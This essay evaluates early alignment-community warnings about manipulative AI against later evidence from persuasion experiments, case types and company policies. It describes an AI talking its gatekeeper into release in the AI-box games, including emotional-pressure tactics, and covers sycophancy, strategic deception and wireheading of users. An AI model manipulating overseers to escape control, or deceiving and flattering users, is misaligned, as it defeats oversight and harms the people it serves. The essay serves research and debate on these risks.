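# Early warnings from the alignment community about manipulative AI, and how well they have held up

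## Who gave the warnings, what the words mean, and how a warning is scored

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Since about 2001, researchers and writers working on it have warned that AI systems might influence their users in harmful ways: talking them into things, flattering them, making them emotionally attached, deceiving them, or changing what they want. For most of that time nobody could test the idea, because no AI system could hold a decent conversation. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) came into wide use at the end of 2022. Lawsuits, psychiatric case reports, chat logs, company figures and controlled experiments since then make it possible to check the old warnings against events.

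### The alignment community

"Alignment community" here means the researchers and writers concerned with making advanced AI do what people intend, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, its more technical sister site the Alignment Forum, a few institutes, and the safety teams of AI labs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the group to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) and AI safety itself. These ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

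Much of the writing appeared outside academic journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. Old predictions are easier to check in some ways because forum posts are dated and objections often appear in the comments. But most posts went through no formal review, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed's work, points to a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk of monoculture. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), other critics fault the field for excluding people outside the in-group.

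It is harder to say where the group ends. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing, but argue that it clashes with how people in the field think and talk. The definition would also make nearly everyone who ever worried about chatbots a member, so there would be no point in asking who saw the problem first.

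A narrower boundary is the social divide between alignment and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies bias, fairness and accountability. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) traces the ethics side to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the alignment side to control theory and to people who want to reduce existential risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people on the same side. But their keyword count put 51% of authors with at least two papers in a "mixed" category, so the boundary is unclear for many individuals.

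Lab ethics teams are hard to classify. DeepMind, an AI company, set up its Ethics and Society unit in October 2017, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists it alongside the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that is clearly part of the alignment community. Such a team may share an employer and some concerns with alignment researchers, but it tends to draw on the training and literature of a neighbouring field, so its warnings count here as coming from that field. If alignment researchers also signed a warning, both fields get credit. Psychiatrists, social scientists and journalists count as outside the community unless they were also publishing within it when they gave the warning.

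### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Several of the warnings depend on how companies train chatbots. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the basic sequence as pretraining on text, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that begin at random values. They feed it text, have it guess each next word, and nudge the numbers so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text, sales patter and love letters included.
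2. People read pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A company can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
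4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained network helps to keep the text sensible.

Companies now add other kinds of training, such as automatic checks on code and mathematics and grades from other AI models. But in the basic loop, truth and the user's welfare affect training only through raters' approval, and a pleasing answer can win approval just as an accurate one can. Cotra (2021) adds in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that developers see the good scores without learning much about how the model gets them.

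### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, dependence, wireheading

People use these words loosely, sometimes for the same event. An example can show how they differ. An accountant with enough savings for four months tells an AI assistant that she wants to quit her job and open a bakery.

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether with good reasons or bad ones. If the assistant points out that four months is short and suggests trying a weekend market stall first, and she decides to wait, it has persuaded her and nothing has gone wrong. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) calls this rational persuasion, since the reasons are in the open and she can check them.

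Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job and once told an AI assistant about a humiliating meeting with her manager. If the assistant brings up that meeting every time she wavers, it can be manipulating her even if everything it says is true. Jones and Bergen add that manipulation is covert, but the definition here leaves that out because flattery can work on someone who knows it is flattery. They also concede that there may be no clear line between manipulation and other influence, for instance when a speaker selects only the facts that suit one side. A rough test, which they take from earlier work on autonomy, is whether the woman would still endorse her change of mind if she later saw how it happened, or would feel "played".

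Deception means producing a false belief in someone. For example, the assistant might tell the accountant, with no basis, that bakeries in her town hardly ever fail. In everyday use the word implies an intention to mislead, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions at all. A broader definition avoids this question by counting any output that leaves people believing something false, but it doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic misleading. Jones and Bergen accept the broad definition but use a separate term, strategic deception, for output that becomes false when rewards or instructions favour it. If the assistant quotes accurate failure rates to a bank but understated ones to the accountant because its rewards or instructions favour doing so, that is strategic deception, whether or not the assistant has intentions. They suggest that such behaviour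 could come from examples in the pretraining text, reward during later training, or instructions in the conversation, none of which requires the model to have a motive.

Sycophancy overlaps with both. It means putting agreement, praise or validation ahead of accuracy or the user's interests, as when the assistant calls the bakery plan brilliant because she clearly hopes to hear that.

Dependence is a pattern of use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people, sleep, work or their own judgement. It can develop even if no single message contains anything bad. The accountant could get excellent advice throughout and still talk about the bakery with the assistant until three every morning, stop discussing it with her sister, and feel unable to decide anything without asking the assistant.

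Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Wireheading of users means raising a person's measured satisfaction by acting on the person, without giving them what they value. If the company scores the assistant on how content the accountant says she is, the assistant could raise its score by helping her find better work, or by soothing her every evening until she gives top marks to a life she still has good reason to change. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) draws the same contrast between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live a good life. If the soothing makes her stop wanting the bakery, a preference shift has also happened, because the system serving her has changed what she wants. Wireheading is the hardest of the terms to apply, since friends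 and therapists also help people make peace with their jobs, and from outside the two can look much the same.

### The main warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, gave the earliest of the eight main warnings. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he told a mailing list about two chat sessions in which he had played an AI trying to talk its human gatekeeper into letting it out. His essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) is about candy bars and video games, not AI, but it is on the list because of its argument about competing sellers. *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts social manipulation among the abilities an AI could use to take control of the world.

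From 2018, attention moved towards less dramatic routes. Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on digital money, asked whether an AI that sincerely tries to help could still damage its users' values. The next year Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, wrote about measurable proxies. Cotra's 2021 essay directly addresses training on human feedback. Persuasion is the main subject of only two of the later texts, Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) and Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021).

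| Date | Author | Warning | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2002 | Yudkowsky | An AI could talk its keeper into releasing it, using text alone | Concerns AI well beyond human ability |
| 16 March 2007 | Yudkowsky | Competing sellers keep making products more tempting, even once they harm buyers | About food and games |
| 2014 | Bostrom | An AI could manipulate people to escape control and gain support | Concerns ability beyond the rest of civilisation combined |
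| 2018 | Wei Dai | Even AI that tries to help could corrupt human values | Posed as a neglected problem, with no date |
| 17 March 2019 | Christiano | Pursuing what is easy to measure ends in manipulating people | Gradual, with no date |
| 20 November 2020 | Kokotajlo | Persuasion tools could weaken society's ability to reason together | Expects slow and modest change |
| 21 September 2021 | Cotra | Training on approval could produce models that please people against their long-term interests | Concerns very powerful models |
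| 2021 | Barnes | Companion and assistant bots could sway opinions through long contact | Gives rough probabilities |

These eight observations came from one circle of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Kokotajlo opens with quotations from Wei Dai. Christiano thanks Wei Dai for one of his central examples and says that none of his concerns are new. Barnes credits many of her ideas to Carl Shulman, another researcher in the circle.

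### Scoring a warning

A warning can be right about the cause of a harm but wrong about who suffers it. A single verdict would hide that difference, so each warning is scored on four separate questions.

- Mechanism: why would harm arise? If a warning blames training on approval, that training has to turn out to be a cause of the behaviour. It isn't enough for the two to occur together.
- Form: what would the harm look like? A forecast of voters swayed by propaganda earns nothing here for a teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot.
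- Scale: whom would it hit, and how many of them?
- Timing: when would it come, and at what level of AI ability?

A warning can hold up, partly hold up, fail, or remain open on each question. If the author made no claim on a question, the entry stays blank, which counts as neither an error nor a success.

Barnes's warning is specific enough to score. Her "companion bot" is a persona tailored to one individual, who may use it as much as they like. To meet her definition, the bot must have about a 50% chance of forming an emotional bond with that person after some months, and must then affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. She argued that this could be possible in five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031. She gave a 30% chance that it would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave the same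 figure for an assistant that people trust over their friends, and 15% for a much stronger kind of persuasion. She called these "very made-up numbers", but a reader can still compare each part of the warning with events. Christiano's essay gives no dates or rates, so a reader can score it mostly on the mechanism and form it describes.

A warning also has to be judged under the conditions it specifies, so a weaker chatbot's success or failure at persuading somebody neither confirms nor refutes a claim about superhuman AI. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, that is little evidence against the forecast. Kokotajlo's 5% was his credence that persuasion tools might matter more than alignment itself, not his estimate of the chance that they do harm.

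The biggest danger in scoring old warnings is probably selection bias. For almost any outcome, a forum with many thousands of dated posts will contain one that fits. The best protection is to fix the list of warnings before scoring them and keep those that score poorly.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Yudkowsky called the results of his own box sessions "strictly anecdotal evidence", and his rules kept the conversations secret. The evidence since 2023 is better but very uneven. The main kinds are ranked below, weakest first, by how well they can show whether a chatbot caused harm.

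1. An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account, written to win. When a judge lets a case proceed, that is not a finding that the account is true, since courts at that stage generally take the alleged facts as given. Chat logs quoted in a complaint are worth more than the story around them, though lawyers choose the excerpts.
2. In a case report, a clinician describes a patient, usually with a history and a diagnosis. It can establish that a kind of harm occurs and what it looks like. With one patient and no comparison, it can't say how common the harm is or what would have happened without the chatbot.
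3. Chat-log studies show what both parties wrote, turn by turn, across many conversations. Researchers can see whether the chatbot introduced a false belief or only went along with it. But people who hand over their logs are seldom typical users, and the logs leave out most of the person's life.
4. Company statistics cover whole user populations, which nobody outside can match, and they are the best evidence on scale. The company picks the definitions and decides what to publish. A count of distressed users also doesn't reveal how many arrived distressed.
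5. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to different chatbots, or to none, so that a difference between large enough groups is probably due to the chatbot. This is the strongest evidence on mechanism. Its weakness is reach: experiments tend to be short, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce a psychosis.

The gap between the company figures and the experiments is wider than it may look. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults develop an illness each year. Among 100 million users, about 20,000 would then fall ill in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have chat logs full of their symptoms. Severe harms are rare, so experiments mostly miss them, and the case for a causal link has to rest on weaker kinds of evidence that agree with each other.

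## The warning that a machine could talk anyone into anything

The oldest warning is about an AI that can do nothing except send text to a person. In the early 2000s a common proposal for handling dangerous AI was to keep it on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they felt sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail at the human end, because an AI much more intelligent than its keeper could talk the keeper into letting it out. The argument has three premises:

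1. Text alone can change what a person believes and does.
2. Skill at changing minds grows with intelligence.
3. Nobody's resolve can withstand enough of that skill.

The claim about text is hardly in doubt, since people often change their minds over letters and books. Intelligence plausibly helps too, though in 2002 nobody could say how much. The argument depends mostly on the claim about resolve. In the dialogue Yudkowsky wrote to introduce the idea, a sceptic insists that he can always just say no. The other speaker replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out", so the power to refuse wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky also argued that when people can't think of an argument that would move them, this shows only that they failed to find one.

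That is a good reason to distrust a keeper's confidence, but it doesn't show that a winning argument exists. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can draw with any opponent, because extra skill soon stops making a difference. In chess, a much stronger player nearly always wins. The question is whether persuading a determined person is more like chess or noughts and crosses.

Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence*, where an AI with the "superpower" of social manipulation could persuade its gatekeepers to release it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a weaker claim in October 2023. He expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. An AI could fit Altman's description by persuading more people than the best human persuaders do, even if many people still refused it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that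 can persuade a particular person who has already decided not to give in.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to test the claim about resolve by playing the AI over text chat. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each game had to last at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if the AI was still in its box at the end of their respective games.

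After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words didn't count. The AI player controlled the facts of the story, so if the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could announce that a working cure had arrived.

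Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started losing.

The LessWrong user Tuxedage repeated the game in 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, after an earlier loss as the AI. Tuxedage worked from a script and advised future players to target the gatekeeper's emotions and leave no time to think. Tuxedage lost twice more that September, and thought the AI had rarely won in the many games people had played.

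SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who gave in to Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and suggested that the game had brought on a temporary "phase". A later change of mind would be little help with a real AI, which would already be out of the box.

The games are weak evidence for the warning. The transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in because of an argument, curiosity, or a wish to help make a point about AI safety. The gatekeepers were volunteers already interested in the question, and in Yudkowsky's first two games giving in cost them only $10 or $20. Because a human played the AI, a gatekeeper who held out didn't show that a superhuman AI would fail, so no result could have counted against the warning. At most, the AI player's wins suggest that some people who feel sure they would hold firm are wrong.

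### Reasons to think people are hard to persuade

Barnes takes AI persuasion seriously, but *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that a machine could talk anyone into anything. Early humans who could talk others into acting against their own interests would have gained from it, and those who fell for such talk would have lost. Evolution should therefore have made people resistant to most easy tricks, at least in short conversations with people they have no reason to trust. Deliberate searches for such tricks haven't turned up much. Her example is MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, though she suspects the CIA ran it badly.

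In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued more broadly that most attempts at mass persuasion achieve little, because people compare a message with what they already believe, consider the speaker's competence and motives, and judge the quality of the reasons. Research on political campaigns mostly supports his view. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Barnes cites propaganda studies that found effects of one or two percentage points of vote share, and notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

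Neither argument rules out a machine that persuades better than people do. Humans evolved to handle persuasion by other humans, who get tired and need a minute or two to write a paragraph. Barnes thought that a shortage of personalised human time was limiting political persuasion, and that friends and partners probably have far more influence than canvassers. Mercier's account also allows for such a machine, because more reasons should move a person who weighs reasons.

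### Early experiments with chatbots

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gave an early sign that a chatbot could shift settled beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months.

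According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal has since issued an expression of concern about the study, after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, lists unevenly applied screening rules and stray rows in the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still show a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20%. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations work even when people think the AI is human, so a special trust in machines probably doesn't explain the effect.

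Testing whether AI persuades better than people requires human persuaders in the same experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds of a participant ending up closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that didn't end level (1.81 / 2.81). Without the details, its lead was small enough to be chance.

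A stricter test used cash incentives. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for a quiz. (Many people cite the paper's first version under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers picked the answer they argued for, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 67.5% of the time and the paid humans 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. That rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall, but it was better at misleading people.

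Other early comparisons found, on average, practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a standardised effect of 0.02, where 0.2 is usually considered small. But its search ended in May 2025, and much of its material was already old. Five of its twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages with no conversation. The lack of conversation probably matters a good deal, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message.

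### AI against expert persuaders

The best comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and models from several companies. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human.

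| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the topics, and typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on topics they had picked | 8.3 |
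| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the top prize was £1,000. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

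Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

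The machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue thinks "both faster and better" than its keeper. So far the experiments support "faster" much more than "better". They also look rather different from the box games, where Tuxedage relied on emotional pressure. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, who worked on several of the main studies and attributes the models' persuasiveness to the many factual claims they make for their side.

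### Does more intelligence mean more persuasion?

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best test of the claim that persuasive skill grows with intelligence. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. That gain is real but modest, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect it among models that companies had already trained for chat.

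Later training mattered more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small free model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Persuasion therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, and someone with a modest budget can train it into a fairly weak model.

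Giving a model personal information has increased its persuasiveness less than many people feared. In the same study, facts about the user added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. The debates with GPT-4 had looked like an exception until Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error and could no longer show that GPT-4 with personal details beat GPT-4 without them. All of these tests gave a model a few facts for one short exchange, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that has talked with someone every day for months.

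### Accuracy

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 study, when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. On average in their experiments, opinions shifted by 9.4 points and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

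But false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more claims runs short of good ones. A chatbot can also persuade while sticking to the truth. In the conspiracy study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

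People can't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem for Mercier's view. People may be good at judging whether a claim fits with what they know, but they can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle. If people weigh each extra claim as another reason, the AI is mostly informing them, or deceiving them where the claim is false. If they take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, the AI is exploiting a weakness in their judgement.

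### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, and the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

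The drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted better. One possible reason is that the chatbot there addressed the specific evidence behind each person's belief, whereas people in the policy experiments heard general arguments on subjects many of them may not have cared much about. All these figures come from only one or two conversations with each person. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

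### How well people resist

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. The difference is large, but the AI still failed to persuade about half of the opponents it talked to, even though agreeing had no consequences for them.

Warning people does not seem to be enough to protect them from AI persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for candidates in three national elections. In the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still moved their preferences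 by more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

A bad experience with a persuader reduces its influence more than a warning does. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly a point of that lead with each question. The decline came when it argued for wrong answers. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT, arguing against common misconceptions about economics, also changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased.

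Of these experiments, the quiz is probably the closest to the box game, because quiz takers lost money if they gave in to a false argument and knew that their partner might mislead them. But unlike the gatekeepers, none of them had resolved in advance to refuse one particular request.

### What AI companies did about it

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test their models for, and in 2025 they moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's original list, from December 2023, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and left it to be covered by its rules on how models should behave and on political uses of its products. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, out of concern that people could misuse a model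 to systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high.

OpenAI's choice has some justification, since a shift of 13 points that shrinks to 2 within a year is not obviously as dangerous as help with a biological weapon. But persuasiveness can jump between releases of nominally the same model, as it did between the two versions of GPT-4o, and a company that doesn't measure it in each release could easily miss the change.

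### Scoring the warning

| | AI persuades better than expert humans | AI can persuade anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: size and training both help, but the lead comes mostly from speed | Open |
| Form | Held up for text conversations between strangers | Open: nobody has run a fair test of a determined gatekeeper |
| Scale | Held up across nearly all the groups tested | Open: current AI leaves about half of its opponents unconvinced |
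| Timing | Held up: it came before AI that beats people at everything | No date given |

The column on expert humans mainly tests Altman's forecast, which has done well. The forecast would have looked doubtful as late as mid-2025, when the pooled studies showed a tie. It could still fail for speech, for meetings in person, or when the rival is a persuader the listener already knows and trusts, because the 2026 experiments covered none of these.

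The claim that AI could persuade anyone remains open because it concerns systems far beyond any these experiments tested. The results give some reason to doubt that the present method of making many claims could persuade everyone. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points. Each tripling seems to add about the same amount, so another 4 points would take roughly 110 claims. At the AI's usual length per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words in a quarter of an hour, faster than most people read. An AI that could persuade anyone would therefore need some other method, such as a long relationship, a threat, or an argument nobody has thought of yet.

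## Persuasion tools in the hands of states, parties and advertisers

The box argument assumes an AI with an aim of its own. Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he wrote at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, needs no such assumption. In his account, governments, parties, companies and movements do the manipulating, and AI makes them better at it. He listed six kinds of tool:

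- Analysers extend the focus groups and A/B tests that campaigns already use. (An A/B test shows two versions of a message to different people and keeps the one that works better.)
- Feeders are the recommendation systems and search engines that choose what people see.
- Chatbots could attract millions of daily users by being engaging, and their owners could then retrain them to argue for a government or an ideology.
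- Coaches follow a conversation and advise one person on how to win over the other.
- Drugs might make people more suggestible, perhaps in combination with a coach.
- An "Imperius curse" is an input that makes its target agree to a request. Kokotajlo presumed that it wouldn't work on humans. It might work on an AI, because an attacker could steal a copy and try inputs until one succeeded.

Analysers and feeders already existed in 2020. Kokotajlo thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, so his warning is largely about who chooses which true things people hear.

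He had several reasons to expect the tools to improve, even without AI that matches humans in general. Some persuasion techniques work only on the right person at the right moment, and no human gets enough practice to find them, but a system with records of millions of conversations might. Language models can easily estimate a person's ideology from what they write, and engineers can train a system towards anything they can measure. Earlier propagandists had to wait for slow and unreliable signs of success, whereas software can learn constantly from a whole population.

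Even small gains in persuasion could matter. Kokotajlo thought a 10% rise in the rate at which an idea spreads would be "a big deal". If each round of sharing reaches 10% more people than it otherwise would, and the gains compound, the tenth round reaches about 2.6 times as many (1.1^10).

A movement could use such tools to recruit outsiders and keep its own members. Large movements have more money and data, so Kokotajlo expected a shift towards fewer and stronger ideologies. A commenter replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would still damage public debate, and Kokotajlo accepted the point. Either way, he feared that society would get worse at noticing and solving its problems, including the ones AI creates.

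Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that better tools for making arguments would instead help whichever side is right. He thought science and business moved towards the truth overall, but religion and politics did not.

He was careful about the size of the danger. He expected slow progress, improving defences and a real but not massive decline in public reasoning, and he gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than alignment.

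### The forecast for 2024 and 2026

In August 2021, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* gave the idea a timeline. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023's, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

In his version of 2024, Russia uses language models for cheap astroturfing, posts that pass for the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Publishers have AI write many versions of a text and test them on readers. Some models are trained on a new kind of reward, which rises with how far pollsters find that the content moves readers towards opinion X. Political campaigns do this a lot. Newsfeeds gently steer users away from writing things that moderators would remove, and chatbots are rewarded for bringing users round to better views. China pursues the same technology with more enthusiasm.

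In his forecast for 2026, countries have a patchwork of poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda. The internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Much of the split happens because good models for censorship and propaganda are expensive to build. Small organisations use a big company's software and accept its slant, while a religious coalition that builds its own gets a buggy system that is years behind.

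Kokotajlo also commented on Barnes's 2021 essay. He thought even her assistant bot was more extreme than anything he expected within five years, but he described a less dramatic scenario that he still considered dangerous. In it, by 2026, AI has cut the cost of censorship a hundredfold, and political content made with the latest tools moves opinion twice as far as similar content did in 2020.

### The case that the fears were overblown

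Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the main opposing argument in *Misinformation reloaded?*, which addressed three fears about AI and false information.

One fear is that AI will flood the internet with falsehoods. One counterargument is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, because a larger supply doesn't give them more time to read it. Plenty of misinformation already exists, but much of it goes unnoticed, and a small group of very active users consumes most of what does get read.

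Photoshop made convincing fakes possible long before AI did, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. Both facts weaken the concern that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. Misleading content is also so rare that AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

The third fear is that AI will tailor lies to each reader. Simon and his co-authors answered that AI lowers the cost of writing a message but not of delivering it, and that targeted political messages had shown small effects at best.

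This reasoning applies better to a campaign or a foreign state than to the owner of a platform, because outsiders have to buy or earn attention, while a company with a popular newsfeed or chatbot already has an audience. The three authors also concentrated on false information, while Kokotajlo worried more about selection. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies, and they set aside chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which they called "entirely speculative" at the time.

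### The 2024 elections

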